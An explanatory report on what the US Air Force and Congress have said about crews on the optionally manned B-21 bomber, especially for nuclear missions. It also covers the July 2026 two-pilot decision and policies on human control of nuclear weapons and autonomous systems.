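# What the US Air Force has said about crews on nuclear bombers and the optionally manned B-21

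## What does "optionally manned" mean, and is it a requirement for the B-21?

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that Northrop Grumman is building for the US Air Force. It is dual-capable, meaning the Air Force intends it to deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons. Bombers are one leg of the US nuclear "triad", along with land-based and submarine-launched missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the bomber leg now consists of 20 B-2s and the B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons, which numbered 46 in the State Department's last published count, in 2022. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s and expects the first to arrive at Ellsworth Air Force Base, South Dakota, by 2027.

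The Air Force first wanted a Next Generation Bomber in service by 2018, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled it in April 2009. At the end of 2010, Gates approved its successor, the Long Range Strike Bomber, or LRS-B. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, and the Air Force renamed the aircraft the B-21 in 2016.

The B-21 is "optionally manned", meaning its design is supposed to let it fly with or without a crew. But Air Force leaders have said many times that they want people aboard for nuclear missions. How much those statements limit the aircraft depends on what the "optionally manned" requirement covers.

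### Ways of flying without a crew

An aircraft with nobody aboard may be remotely piloted or autonomous. A pilot on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft, such as the Reaper drone, over a data link. Onboard software flies an autonomous aircraft without continuous human direction, though people set its mission and may be able to recall it.

The difference between remote piloting and autonomous flight matters a lot for a stealth bomber, which is meant to fly deep into defended airspace. An enemy there will try to jam its communication links, and its own radio emissions can help reveal it. Remote piloting needs a link nearly all the time, while autonomous flight can go without one for long stretches but leaves more to the software. The word "unmanned" covers both, and officials have rarely said which they mean for the B-21.

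"Optionally manned" is looser still. People use it for at least four different things:

1. Design provisions: the aircraft has the controls, computing and communications that uncrewed flight would need, or has room for them.
2. Tested uncrewed flight: a B-21 has taken off, flown and landed with nobody aboard.
3. Uncrewed conventional missions: the Air Force sends B-21s out without crews to gather intelligence or to strike with ordinary weapons.
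4. Uncrewed nuclear missions: the Air Force sends out a B-21 with a nuclear weapon and no crew.

An aircraft can carry provisions for uncrewed flight for years before anyone tests them, and an air force that uses an uncrewed aircraft for reconnaissance may not trust it with nuclear weapons, so evidence of one step is not evidence of the next. Most of the public record concerns design provisions. In its July 2026 summary, the Congressional Research Service counted more than 200 flights by one B-21 and listed no uncrewed flight among the programme's milestones.

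### From an open question to an order

On 14 May 2009, a month after he cancelled the earlier bomber, Gates testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Government Executive's *Gates says next-generation bomber might fly without pilot* (2009) paraphrased him as saying he was considering making the next bomber a pilotless aircraft. His own words, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Last Manned Aircraft?*, were more tentative. He expected the coming defence reviews to examine "whether, for example, the follow-on bomber needs to have a pilot in it".

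A week later, Gen. Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, told an audience in Washington that the new bomber should be nuclear-capable, "and that means it probably should be manned", according to Government Executive's *Air Force chief is wary of pilotless bomber*. He linked nuclear weapons to a crew before the B-21 requirement existed.

The fullest account of what happened next is *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (Young, 2022), a doctoral dissertation by an Air Force officer who interviewed Gates, Schwartz and most of the others involved. Through 2010, senior officials under Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, worked out what the new bomber should be able to do, but they could not agree on the crew. Some in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted an uncrewed aircraft, which would put no crew at risk, stay up longer and cost less over its life. The Air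 Force and Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, wanted the bomber to be optionally manned.

Schwartz and Gen. Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command, accepted that an uncrewed aircraft might be best for long, low-risk flights, but they considered a person in the cockpit essential where communications were poor, and above all for releasing a nuclear weapon. The disagreement reached Gates, who chose the optionally manned version because it would let the bomber "adapt to different kinds of environments".

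In 2010 "optionally manned" was the position of the people who wanted to keep a cockpit, although the term now sounds like a step towards removing the crew. Young relied on interviews given more than ten years after the event, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were, but Schwartz's public remark from 2009 supports the same account.

The same group also settled the nuclear role. The Air Force had first planned the cancelled bomber as a purely conventional aircraft, and added the nuclear mission after Chilton made clear in 2007 that he would not support the bomber without it. By 2010 the remaining issue was how many of the new bombers should have the special wiring, communications and hardening. Chilton put the cost of equipping every aircraft at 10 to 15 per cent of the programme, and the group decided to equip them all.

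Gates announced the result on 6 January 2011. In his *Statement on department budget and efficiencies* (2011), he described a "nuclear-capable penetrating bomber" and said in the next sentence that it would have "the option of being piloted remotely", so here he did specify the kind of uncrewed flight.

The binding directive came some weeks later, and most of it is still secret. The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* quotes a passage from it, using papers the outlet obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In it, the Secretary of Defense directs the Air Force to produce a long-range penetrating bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations", with range, payload and survivability balanced against production cost. The article gives no date for the directive.

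According to Young, Gates signed a memorandum entitled "Long Range Strike and Penetrating Bomber Capabilities" on 18 February 2011. Young's sources for it include the Inspector General's audit that The War Zone obtained, and his list of its published requirements includes "manned and unmanned operations", so this is almost certainly the same document. Michael Donley, then Secretary of the Air Force, also confirmed to reporters that a classified Gates memorandum gave the service its direction for the bomber, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

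Optional manning is a requirement for the B-21. Young lists it among the programme's key performance parameters, the handful of requirements that a design has to meet, alongside nuclear capability and a price cap of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars. The War Zone, in its account of the audit, also calls it "a core requirement". The aircraft must be capable of flying with or without a crew, but the published passage does not oblige the Air Force to fly any particular mission without one, or set a date by which it must be able to.

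### What the auditors and the Air Force have added

The directive came to light through the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Long Range Strike-Bomber* (2015), dated 8 September 2015. The Pentagon's auditors checked whether early planning was adequate before the programme's next formal milestone, and whether it met users' requirements. They concluded that it was on track. The report was originally secret; Albon (2017), in *DOD IG releases heavily redacted 2015 B-21 audit*, reported its release on 8 November 2017.

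The War Zone took the audit as proof that the B-21 would be able to fly uncrewed much earlier in its service life than many reports had suggested. It expected crews to fly surveillance and communications-relay missions at first, with uncrewed flights taking over once the systems were proven. That is a sensible guess about how the Air Force might proceed, but the published wording establishes only what the aircraft must eventually be able to do.

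The evidence on timing is better, and it points to a later date. Gertler (2015) wrote *Long Range Strike Bomber Begins to Emerge* for the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, after a discussion with Air Force officials on 1 September 2015, a week before the date on the audit. He reported that the first aircraft would have crews and that uncrewed operation would be "possible several years after" initial operating capability, the point at which a first unit can use a new system in operations. The two documents are reasonably consistent if the builder includes the provisions from the start and the Air Force begins using them later.

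The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force B-21 Raider Long-Range Strike Bomber* (2021) repeats the statement almost word for word, changing only the aircraft's name. Both versions appear to go back to the 2015 discussion, so the 2021 report should not count as independent confirmation. It adds that the B-21 will be capable of being flown by a crew "or piloted remotely", which echoes Gates's announcement.

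By July 2026 the wording had become more cautious. The Congressional Research Service now writes that officials have "reportedly said" the B-21 could fly without a crew, while the Air Force focuses on operations with two pilots. Earlier that month the Air Force had made the two-pilot crew official in an announcement carried by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles.

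The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the aircraft as "nuclear capable and designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". "Designed to accommodate" is weaker than the directive's "capable of", because an aircraft can have provisions for unmanned flight without the equipment needed for it. The difference in wording deserves little weight, though, because the fact sheet is a publicity document that still gives "Mid-2020s" as the date of entry into service, and the Air Force cannot amend an order from the Secretary of Defense by rewording a web page. The fact sheet does support the first meaning in the list above, design provisions.

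### Do the nuclear and uncrewed requirements apply to the same flight?

The nuclear requirement is also public, and parts of it are much more detailed. In *H. R. 4310*, the defence policy act for fiscal 2013, the U.S. Congress included a section on the bomber's nuclear certification, the formal finding that an aircraft may carry and employ nuclear weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Act Targets Future Bomber's Nuclear Gap*, the bomber must be able to carry nuclear weapons when it begins initial operations and must be certified within two years after that. The House Armed Services Committee (2012) had wanted it certified by the start of initial operations. President Obama signed the more lenient version on 2 January 2013.

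According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Donley stressed that the Air Force was building the aircraft for conventional strike and that the nuclear mission was not driving its requirements. For years, officials said the first version would not be fully equipped for the nuclear role. But in June 2015 an Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the baseline aircraft would be "nuclear-capable on day one", with all the wiring and structure built in. Certification, which would follow within two years, involves showing that the aircraft works and can carry a nuclear payload, that technicians are qualified to load and handle the weapons, and that the base can store them. That description does not mention how the aircraft is flown.

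The audit contains the most concrete statement. According to the extract in The War Zone, the baseline aircraft will include all the hardware and software needed for the B61-12, a nuclear gravity bomb. The auditors listed the functions as "loading, carrying, releasing, initializing, authorizing, and pre-arming". "Authorizing" here means that the aircraft's equipment passes the weapon the code that unlocks it. The president decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. The list specifies what the aircraft's systems must be able to do to the bomb, but not whether the person operating them must be in the cockpit or could do so remotely over a data link.

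Both requirements are public, but none of these documents shows that the Air Force must be able to send a B-21 on a nuclear strike with nobody aboard. An aircraft can be required to have two capabilities without being required to use them together. Gates announced the two features in consecutive sentences, Young lists them as separate parameters, the act's two deadlines concern only nuclear weapons, and the auditors discussed the two subjects in different passages. The Air Force's fact sheet joins them with "and" in one sentence, but that sentence describes an aircraft, not a mission.

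None of the published wording excludes nuclear missions from the uncrewed option either. Schwartz and Chilton plainly thought it should, but their view comes from interviews, and there is no public evidence that Gates included that exclusion in his order.

The blacked-out pages could contain such an exclusion, or the reverse. Bloomberg's *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog* pointed out in November 2017 that the redactions made it impossible to tell whether the Air Force had released only the favourable conclusions and kept any criticism secret. In one place the Air Force left in the praise for its contracting strategy and blacked out a paragraph just before a sentence about the government taking on development risk. The article was about cost and management, but the same caution applies to the crew, so the lack of a rule on uncrewed nuclear flight in the released text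 is weak evidence about what the full text contains.

The act requires the B-21 to be certified for nuclear weapons within two years of initial operating capability. The officials who spoke to Gertler expected it to fly without a crew only "several years" after initial operating capability. If both timelines hold, the B-21 will be certified for nuclear weapons before it can fly uncrewed, so its first nuclear missions would have people aboard even without a rule requiring a crew.

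## What have Air Force leaders said about crews on nuclear missions?

Neither Gates's published order nor the certification law settles who flies the B-21 on a nuclear mission. For years the best public guide was what officials said, mostly in reply to questions at conferences and press breakfasts. Their remarks differ in weight. Some express a preference, which is what the speaker would like. Others describe a plan, which is what the Air Force intends for now and may change later. None of the statements in this table, which runs to the end of 2022, is a policy on nuclear crews, meaning a decision that binds the people who plan and fly the missions.

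| Date | Speaker and office | About nuclear missions? | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2009 | Gen. Norton Schwartz, Air Force chief of staff | Yes | Preference |
| February 2010 | Lt. Gen. David Deptula, deputy chief of staff for intelligence | Yes | Preference |
| April 2011 | Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, head of Global Strike Command | No | Plan |
| September 2011 | Kowalski | No | Preference, loosely held |
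| May 2012 | Kowalski | No | Forecast about cost |
| December 2014 | Unnamed "senior defense official" | In part | Expectation |
| January 2015 | Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, head of Global Strike Command | No | Plan |
| September 2016 | Gen. Robin Rand, head of Global Strike Command | Yes | Plan for the aircraft, preference for nuclear missions |
| September 2016 | Randall Walden, head of the Rapid Capabilities Office | No | Plan |
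| March 2020 | Gen. Timothy Ray, head of Global Strike Command | No | Plan |
| December 2022 | Ann Stefanek, Air Force spokesperson | No | Report that no decision exists |

### Schwartz and Deptula, before the requirement

Schwartz, the Air Force's most senior officer, said that a nuclear-capable bomber "probably should be manned" on 21 May 2009 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He worded this tentatively because the question was still open, and it was one of those he wanted the coming defence review to answer. According to Government Executive, he thought an uncrewed cargo plane "not that far-fetched", though he doubted that people would board a passenger aircraft with no pilot. He said, "We would have to think seriously" about an uncrewed aircraft delivering nuclear weapons.

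Deptula, who oversaw the Air Force's growing fleet of drones, was blunter. In February 2010 he told a conference sponsored by Aviation Week that there had been a "degree of infatuation" with them. Government Executive's *General warns of unmanned aircraft 'infatuation'* (2010) quotes him as saying of using a drone for a nuclear mission, "Sure, we could do it. Why would you?" Its reporter took him to mean that such missions "would likely require a pilot" and noted that the Air Force had not yet decided whether the next bomber would have a crew.

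Air & Space Forces Magazine, crediting Government Executive, ran Deptula's two sentences together as "We could do it, [but] why would you?" The added "but" is harmless, but the magazine misrepresented the remark when it reported that he had "dispelled any thought that such a craft might be nuclear capable". Deptula had asked a rhetorical question about a mission and had not ruled out an aircraft. He was also responsible for intelligence and drones, not bomber requirements. Eleven months later Gates announced a nuclear-capable bomber with an option for remote piloting, the combination that the magazine had said Deptula ruled out.

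### Kowalski's doubts were about value and cost

Kowalski spoke about the new bomber at least three times after Gates's order. The first time, on 7 April 2011, he only relayed the requirement, telling congressional staff that the aircraft would be nuclear-capable and optionally manned, according to Tasista's article *Global Strike commander talks long-range strike*, from the command's press office.

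He gave his own opinion that September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue* quotes him as saying he had not seen a good argument that, for a global strike mission, there was "any significant advantage to that platform being unmanned". The item dates the conversation only to "last week", at the Air Force Association's conference. He spoke there on 20 September 2011, according to a photograph caption from Air Force Global Strike Command, *Kowalski talks nuclear deterrence and global strike at AFA* (2011), so he met the reporters within a few days of that date.

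Despite the speaker's job, this statement wasn't specifically about nuclear weapons. "Global strike" includes conventional attack, and the magazine quotes nothing from him about nuclear missions in particular. He also called himself "not particularly vested either way". He doubted whether simulation and artificial intelligence were good enough for a "half-a-billion-dollar airplane that consistently comes back to a US base". His mention of artificial intelligence suggests that he was thinking of autonomous flight at least as much as remote piloting.

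Walsh (2011), in *Still Life Left in B-52*, gave a shorter version of Kowalski's remarks at the same conference for The Diplomat. In it, Kowalski says he has not seen "a good argument" for an uncrewed platform on the global strike mission. The article omits the words "significant advantage" and his remark about not being vested, which makes him seem more opposed than he was. But Walsh also reported that Kowalski did not think anyone should treat the choice as binary, and took this as apparent support for optional manning.

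At a breakfast on Capitol Hill in May 2012, he said the price cap of $550 million per aircraft was "probably going to make it difficult to afford an unmanned solution up front". Nextgov's *General* (2012) presented this as a surprising retreat from a central feature of the aircraft, but the retreat was smaller than that because "up front" leaves room for uncrewed flight later. This fits the timetable Air Force officials gave Gertler three years later, with crews first and uncrewed flight afterwards. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disputed the cost argument and guessed that exploring an uncrewed version might add less than 2 per cent to the programme's cost.

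Kowalski argued that the Air Force might not be able to pay for uncrewed flight at first. That would keep a crew aboard on every kind of mission, but the argument would no longer apply once the money was available. It was an outsider, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, who brought up nuclear weapons. He told Nextgov that for some missions, including nuclear delivery, it would be "inconceivable to kick the pilot out of the cockpit", which is a stronger statement than any official in the table made.

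### The unnamed official of 2014

On 12 December 2014, technology journalist Kelsey Atherton interviewed a "senior defense official" at the Pentagon on background, meaning the reporter may use the information but not the source's name. Popular Science published the resulting article, *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, on 17 December.

Atherton paraphrased the official throughout. Asked whether the Long Range Strike Bomber could ever be fully uncrewed, the official replied that "they don't expect to see drones" in the fast-changing, defended airspace that a nuclear bomber might have to enter. Asked what a drone could offer, the official instead talked about the advantages of having pilots in the cockpit, and said that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to. The two also discussed what would happen if an uncrewed aircraft received false instructions, which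 Atherton linked to Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011.

As reported, the official's expectation was about the airspace, not the weapon. Taken literally, it would also rule out uncrewed conventional strikes on well-defended targets, even though the aircraft is being built mainly to strike such targets. Yet the requirement for uncrewed operation stayed in force. The remark makes more sense as an estimate of what drones could do, from someone who plainly preferred pilots, than as a rule about nuclear missions.

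The article's last sentence is much firmer. Atherton writes that the bomber may be optionally manned, but that for nuclear missions it is "safe to assume pilots will always be on board". This is Atherton's inference, not something the official said. It may well be a good one, but "always" is hard to be sure of when the Air Force will probably fly the aircraft for decades.

Later accounts made the official's remark sound firmer. Bednar, summarising the article for the website redOrbit the same week, wrote that "the military did not anticipate" using drones in such places. Atherton had written "they", which could mean the official alone or the whole department, and Bednar took it to mean the department. He credited the line about pilots always being aboard to Atherton. In January 2020, in a C4ISRNET article about Russian bomber plans, Atherton himself wrote that in 2014 "an Air Force roundly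 rejected the notion" of a B-21 carrying nuclear weapons without a crew (the word "official" is presumably missing). But in the original article, a defence official, not identified as Air Force, was answering a broader question and gave only an expectation. A reader of only the 2020 article would reasonably conclude that the Air Force had taken a formal position.

### Wilson keeps the option open

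On 27 January 2015, six weeks after the Popular Science interview, Wilson, Kowalski's successor at Global Strike Command, met the Defense Writers Group, a club of Washington reporters who question officials over breakfast. His remarks are available in a transcript, without a reporter's interpretation, but the group labels it a rush transcript that may contain errors.

A reporter asked whether long-range strike was still a mix of "manned and unmanned". Wilson answered only about the bomber, saying that it "will be optionally manned in the future" and "will be manned to start, for sure" (Defense Writers Group, 2015). On whether technology would at some point allow it to fly without a crew, he said "Potentially", and added, "I think they're keeping options open on that." When the reporter followed up about drones that might fly alongside the bomber, he said he was not at liberty to go further.

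Wilson described a plan with two stages and was certain only about the first. His "they" suggests that someone other than the head of Global Strike Command would decide when to move to the second. He did not say that nuclear missions would be an exception, though he spent much of that morning on nuclear deterrence. The exchange on crews lasted under a minute, and nobody asked him about crews on nuclear missions. His not mentioning an exception is slight evidence that none existed, and somewhat better evidence that the unnamed official's view had not become the standard answer.

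### Rand and Walden on 19 September 2016

Rand took over the command after Wilson. In *Status of Air Force Nuclear and Global Strike Systems*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 9 February 2016, Rand (2016) wrote, "Make no mistake – the LRS-B will be a nuclear bomber." His paragraph on the bomber covers enemy air defences, nuclear certification and a design that can take new technology later, but it doesn't mention the crew.

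Rand addressed that subject seven months later, on a panel about the bomber at the Air Force Association's 2016 conference near Washington. Air Force Secretary Deborah James announced the name Raider the same day. "We're planning on being manned," Rand said, though he expected other systems that support the bomber to be uncrewed. He then said, in words that writers have quoted ever since, "If you had to pin me down, I like the man in the loop". He corrected himself to include women and said that he liked it "very much", "particularly as we do the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons".

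Rand's remarks include both a plan and a preference. "We're planning on being manned" is the command's plan for the whole aircraft. The part about nuclear weapons is his personal preference, as "I like" indicates, and "if you had to pin me down" suggests he knew his view wasn't settled. The word "particularly" shows that he wanted a crew on conventional missions too, though he wanted one most on nuclear missions.

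In most writing on automation, Rand's phrase "in the loop" refers to control. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines a human in the loop as one whose positive input the system requires, and a human "on the loop" as one who supervises it. A pilot on the ground with a working data link meets the first definition. Rand evidently meant a person in the aircraft, since he had just said that it would be "manned" and he named the pilot. Quoting the phrase alone makes a remark about where the pilot sits look like one about who decides to use a nuclear weapon, which Rand was not discussing.

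Walden sat on the same panel. He ran the Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office, which manages the B-21 programme, whereas Rand represented the people who would fly the aircraft. "Right now it's manned, with the option to do unmanned in the future," Walden said. He added that uncrewed flight had "a basic requirement stated" and that the remaining question was "the right timing" for adding it. He made no exception for nuclear missions. His answer is close to the one Wilson gave the year before. It is a better guide to the programme than Rand's, because Walden was responsible for carrying out the requirement and Rand could not cancel it just because he disliked it.

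Walden was describing what the aircraft must be able to do and Rand how he would like to use it, so their answers are compatible. Rand's command would run the aircraft, so his advice on how to use it would carry weight. But his preference would not bind his successors unless somebody wrote it into an order.

In *B-21*, the Air Force's own news story about the panel, Carr quotes Rand on the name, modernisation and his wish for at least a hundred aircraft, but attributes comments on crews only to Walden and says the matter "has been roughly decided". A press report of the same panel led with Rand and said he wanted a pilot in the cockpit "indefinitely". That word is the reporter's and does not appear in Rand's quoted remarks. The same report acknowledged that an optionally manned Raider remained possible in the future.

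Horowitz and his co-authors also quote Rand, but they omit "If you had to pin me down", so his remark reads as a commander's declaration rather than an opinion given under mild pressure. Such cuts are ordinary, and they did not misuse the quotation. They noted that the United States had not said whether the B-21 would fly nuclear missions uncrewed, and judged from officials' statements that this was very unlikely. Their forecast is sound, and they had a broader reason for it. They expected countries that feel secure about their ability to retaliate, as the United States does, to see less benefit in automating nuclear forces.

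### After Rand

Ray succeeded Rand in 2018. In *Right-Sizing Bombers and People* (Tirpak, 2020), an interview of 31 March 2020, he mentioned the B-21's crew only to make a point about staffing. He said the command would eventually need fewer people, partly because a B-1 takes four people to fly and the B-21 would have "a two-person crew". He was evidently planning for a crewed aircraft. He also discussed nuclear missiles and deterrence at some length, but did not say whether nuclear missions affected the size of the crew or whether the B-21 might ever fly without one.

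Gen. Anthony Cotton and Gen. Thomas Bussiere, the next two commanders, made no statement on nuclear crews that has become as well known as Rand's. Both must have answered many questions about the B-21, and either could easily have addressed crews in a transcript that nobody has quoted, so their apparent silence is not evidence that either man had changed the command's view. Crews were in the news again in 2026, when Gen. Stephen Davis led the command.

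The last official statement in the table came with the B-21's public unveiling at Palmdale, California, on 2 December 2022. Speakers at the ceremony did not mention uncrewed flight. When the French news agency AFP asked about it, Stefanek replied that the aircraft was "provisioned for the possibility" but that there had been "no decision to fly without a crew". AFP's *US unveils high-tech B-21 stealth bomber* (2022) includes no further comment from her on the subject.

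Unlike Rand on the nuclear question, Stefanek was speaking for the Air Force as an institution. Her answer covered every mission. As of that week, the B-21 would carry a crew on nuclear missions because the Air Force had not decided to fly it without one on any mission. She did not say that nuclear missions would keep a crew if the Air Force later decided to fly the B-21 without one.

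## How will the B-21 be crewed, and does any rule require people aboard on nuclear missions?

The Air Force settled the B-21's standard crew in July 2026, after almost a year of internal debate over whether the second crew member had to be a pilot. Both options had a crew of two, the number Ray had assumed in 2020. Nobody in the debate is known to have proposed flying the aircraft without people aboard.

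### One pilot or two

On 15 August 2025 Bussiere, who then led Global Strike Command, sent a memo to the Air Force's top leaders and the head of Strategic Command proposing that the B-21 carry one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a crew member who runs sensors and weapons but is not qualified to fly the aircraft. Aviation Week obtained the memo and first reported it that November, in Trimble's *Global Strike Chief Recommends Replacing B-21 Pilot With WSO*.

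Bussiere based his case on how much work the crew would have to do besides flying. He listed weapons, electronic warfare, sensors, battle management and replanning in combat, according to the extracts in The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. He then wrote that "the B-21 will be crewed by one pilot and one weapon systems officer". He could only recommend this crew, though his wording sounds like an order. Lt. Gen. Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff, replied through the press that the memo was "pre-decisional" and that headquarters had not made a decision.

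The proposal had a precedent in the F-15E, a two-seat fighter whose weapon systems officers learn to fly the aircraft in an emergency. The older B-1 and B-52 bombers carry two pilots as well as weapon systems officers, so the Air Force doesn't have to choose between them. The B-21's cockpit has room for only two people, so putting a weapon systems officer in the second seat would leave only one pilot.

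The War Zone took the memo as a strong sign that the B-21 was already highly automated, perhaps with an AI "virtual co-pilot", and that this might one day allow uncrewed flight, though it called fully uncrewed operations "very aspirational". It may be right about the automation, but the memo is weak evidence for it, since the F-15E has flown with one pilot for decades without any such system.

Davis took over the command on 4 November 2025 and gave his first interview as its head in January 2026. When asked in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General* whether the B-21 would still be optionally manned, Davis answered, "That's a future capability for the aircraft," and added that "right now, we're planning for the manned implementation". Wilson and Walden had described the same plan a decade earlier. Davis's answer suggests that the B-21 will enter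 service without a usable uncrewed mode.

Davis made no exception for nuclear missions. Later in the interview he mentioned having to reach certain places to deliver nuclear weapons, but only to explain why the bomber must get past air defences. He said that whether to have one pilot or two was still under discussion. He recalled that the Air Force had debated the same question for the B-2 and chosen two pilots, partly because the aircraft was so expensive and the fleet so small.

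### Fatigue on a 37-hour mission

In June 2025, during Operation Midnight Hammer, B-2 crews flew from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear facilities and straight back. The round trip took about 37 hours, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026). A B-2 has two pilots and a small cot, so one can sleep while the other flies. If they split the time equally, each would spend more than 18 hours at the controls. In practice, each would spend longer, because both are needed for the hardest stretches, such as aerial refuelling and the attack.

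That routine does not work with one pilot and a weapon systems officer. Whenever the pilot slept, the aircraft would depend on its automation and on someone trained to fly it only in an emergency. If the pilot fell ill, nobody aboard would be fully qualified to fly the bomber home. Two pilots would avoid both problems but would have to do all the specialist work on Bussiere's list themselves. Davis expected the B-21 to have much the same crew facilities as the B-2, with space to rest, a toilet and somewhere to prepare food.

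The Air Force has not published its analysis, so the link between these long flights and its eventual choice is the reporters' reasoning. That reasoning is persuasive but not specific to nuclear weapons, since the crews who flew for 37 hours were dropping conventional bombs.

### What the July 2026 decision settles

In *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, the U.S. Air Force stated that the B-21 "will officially operate with a two-pilot crew complement". Its leaders had concluded that two pilots best suited the aircraft's "mission profile". Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, dates the announcement to 9 July.

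To address Bussiere's concern about skills, the Air Force will send selected weapon systems officers, and combat systems officers from the same line of work, to pilot training and then to the B-21. It hopes to keep their combat experience while still having two people aboard who can fly. Davis recalled that B-2 pilots similarly needed experience as navigators or weapon systems officers when that programme began.

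In the release, the Air Force referred only to "extended-duration, long-range strike missions in highly contested environments", which could be conventional or nuclear. It did not mention nuclear missions or uncrewed flight.

This is still the firmest public statement on B-21 crews, because it is a decision by the service's leadership about the whole fleet, whereas Rand expressed a preference in 2016. While the decision stands, the B-21 will fly nuclear missions with two pilots because that is its standard crew for every mission. The Air Force has not announced whether it will ever field the uncrewed mode, or for which missions. It could change the standard crew by the same process that set it, and Trevithick thought it unclear whether single-pilot flights might return.

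The B-21's first nuclear mission is still some way off. On 13 November 2026 the Air Force announced that a B-21 had released a weapon for the first time. The flight took place the week before from Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Cook (2026) in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*. The Air Force described the weapon only as conventional. Trevithick (2026) reported in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon* that two of the six planned test aircraft are flying. He called it "clearly an aggressive ask" to go from there to initial operating capability within a year.

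Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the Air Force will send one of the two test aircraft to Ellsworth to help the base prepare for its first B-21s in 2027. If the Air Force declares initial operating capability that year, Congress's deadline for nuclear certification will fall in 2029. The Air Force plans to arm the B-21 with the B61-12 and the Long Range Stand Off weapon, a nuclear cruise missile.

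### What "in the loop" means in nuclear policy

The July decision is a staffing standard, so it does not guarantee that nuclear missions will always have a crew aboard. None of the main public documents on human control of nuclear weapons guarantees this either.

The best-known policy is in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy. In it, the department promised that "in all cases" a human would stay "in the loop" for every essential step in advising the president on whether to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, and in "executing" what the president decides. This commitment covers the decision and how people carry it out. It cannot require someone to travel with the weapon, because "in all cases" includes land-based and submarine-launched missiles, which carry nobody.

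A person can authorise an aircraft's strikes without being aboard. The Altius, a small armed drone made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. But in a 2023 interview described in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, its remote operator must make the final call to engage or abort.

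A remotely piloted B-21 could in principle work the same way. The president would give the order, and people on the ground would confirm that it was genuine, send the unlocking code over a data link and command the release. A human would be in the loop at each step, though nobody would be aboard. A crew aboard has no authority to use a nuclear weapon until the president gives the order.

The wording of the 2022 promise may be an obstacle to an autonomous nuclear mission, though not to a remotely piloted one. Suppose that people sent off a B-21 on the president's order and its software released the bomb ten hours later with no further human action. For a ballistic missile, the last human act is the launch, and the government evidently regards that as enough. But a bomber can turn back, and its crew would normally act again when releasing the bomb, so "executing" the decision might well require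 a person at that point too. The department did not address this case. The promise is policy rather than law, so a later administration can replace it.

### What Congress has written

Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to what President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed in Lima that November.

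Section 1638 mainly concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons and how it is carried out, and a remote operator can take the "positive human action" it calls for. The section also covers how weapon systems function, so it would apply to software flying a B-21 if that software could weaken the controls on the bomb. It has less force than a typical statutory requirement because Congress wrote "should", attached no penalty and headed the section "Sense of Congress", a label for statements of opinion.

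The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, it requires regular reports on the B-21's costs and milestones, and a plan for the whole bomber fleet through 2040. The Federation lists no provision on crews, and neither does the Institute for Law & AI in its list of the act's most notable AI measures. Both summaries are selective, but the Federation's nuclear specialists are unlikely to have left out a rule that B-21s must carry people on nuclear missions.

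Members of Congress proposed stricter language in 2026. In March, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, described a ban on using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", on the grounds that the decision belongs to the commander in chief. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a ban into its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. It covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version was less specific on autonomous weapons, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate language would pass the full Congress.

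Even if it becomes law, the Senate wording would not require anyone to be aboard. A pilot on the ground could make the launch decision, and software could fly the aircraft as long as it did not make that decision. Slotkin's shorter phrase might also cover software that releases a bomb after a person has decided to use it, but her office's explanation is about who decides.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

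The Pentagon's general rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They cover autonomous functions in armed platforms "remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel", so they apply to crewed aircraft and do not forbid uncrewed ones. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department has never formally defined that phrase, according to Just Security, and the requirement does not mean constant control.

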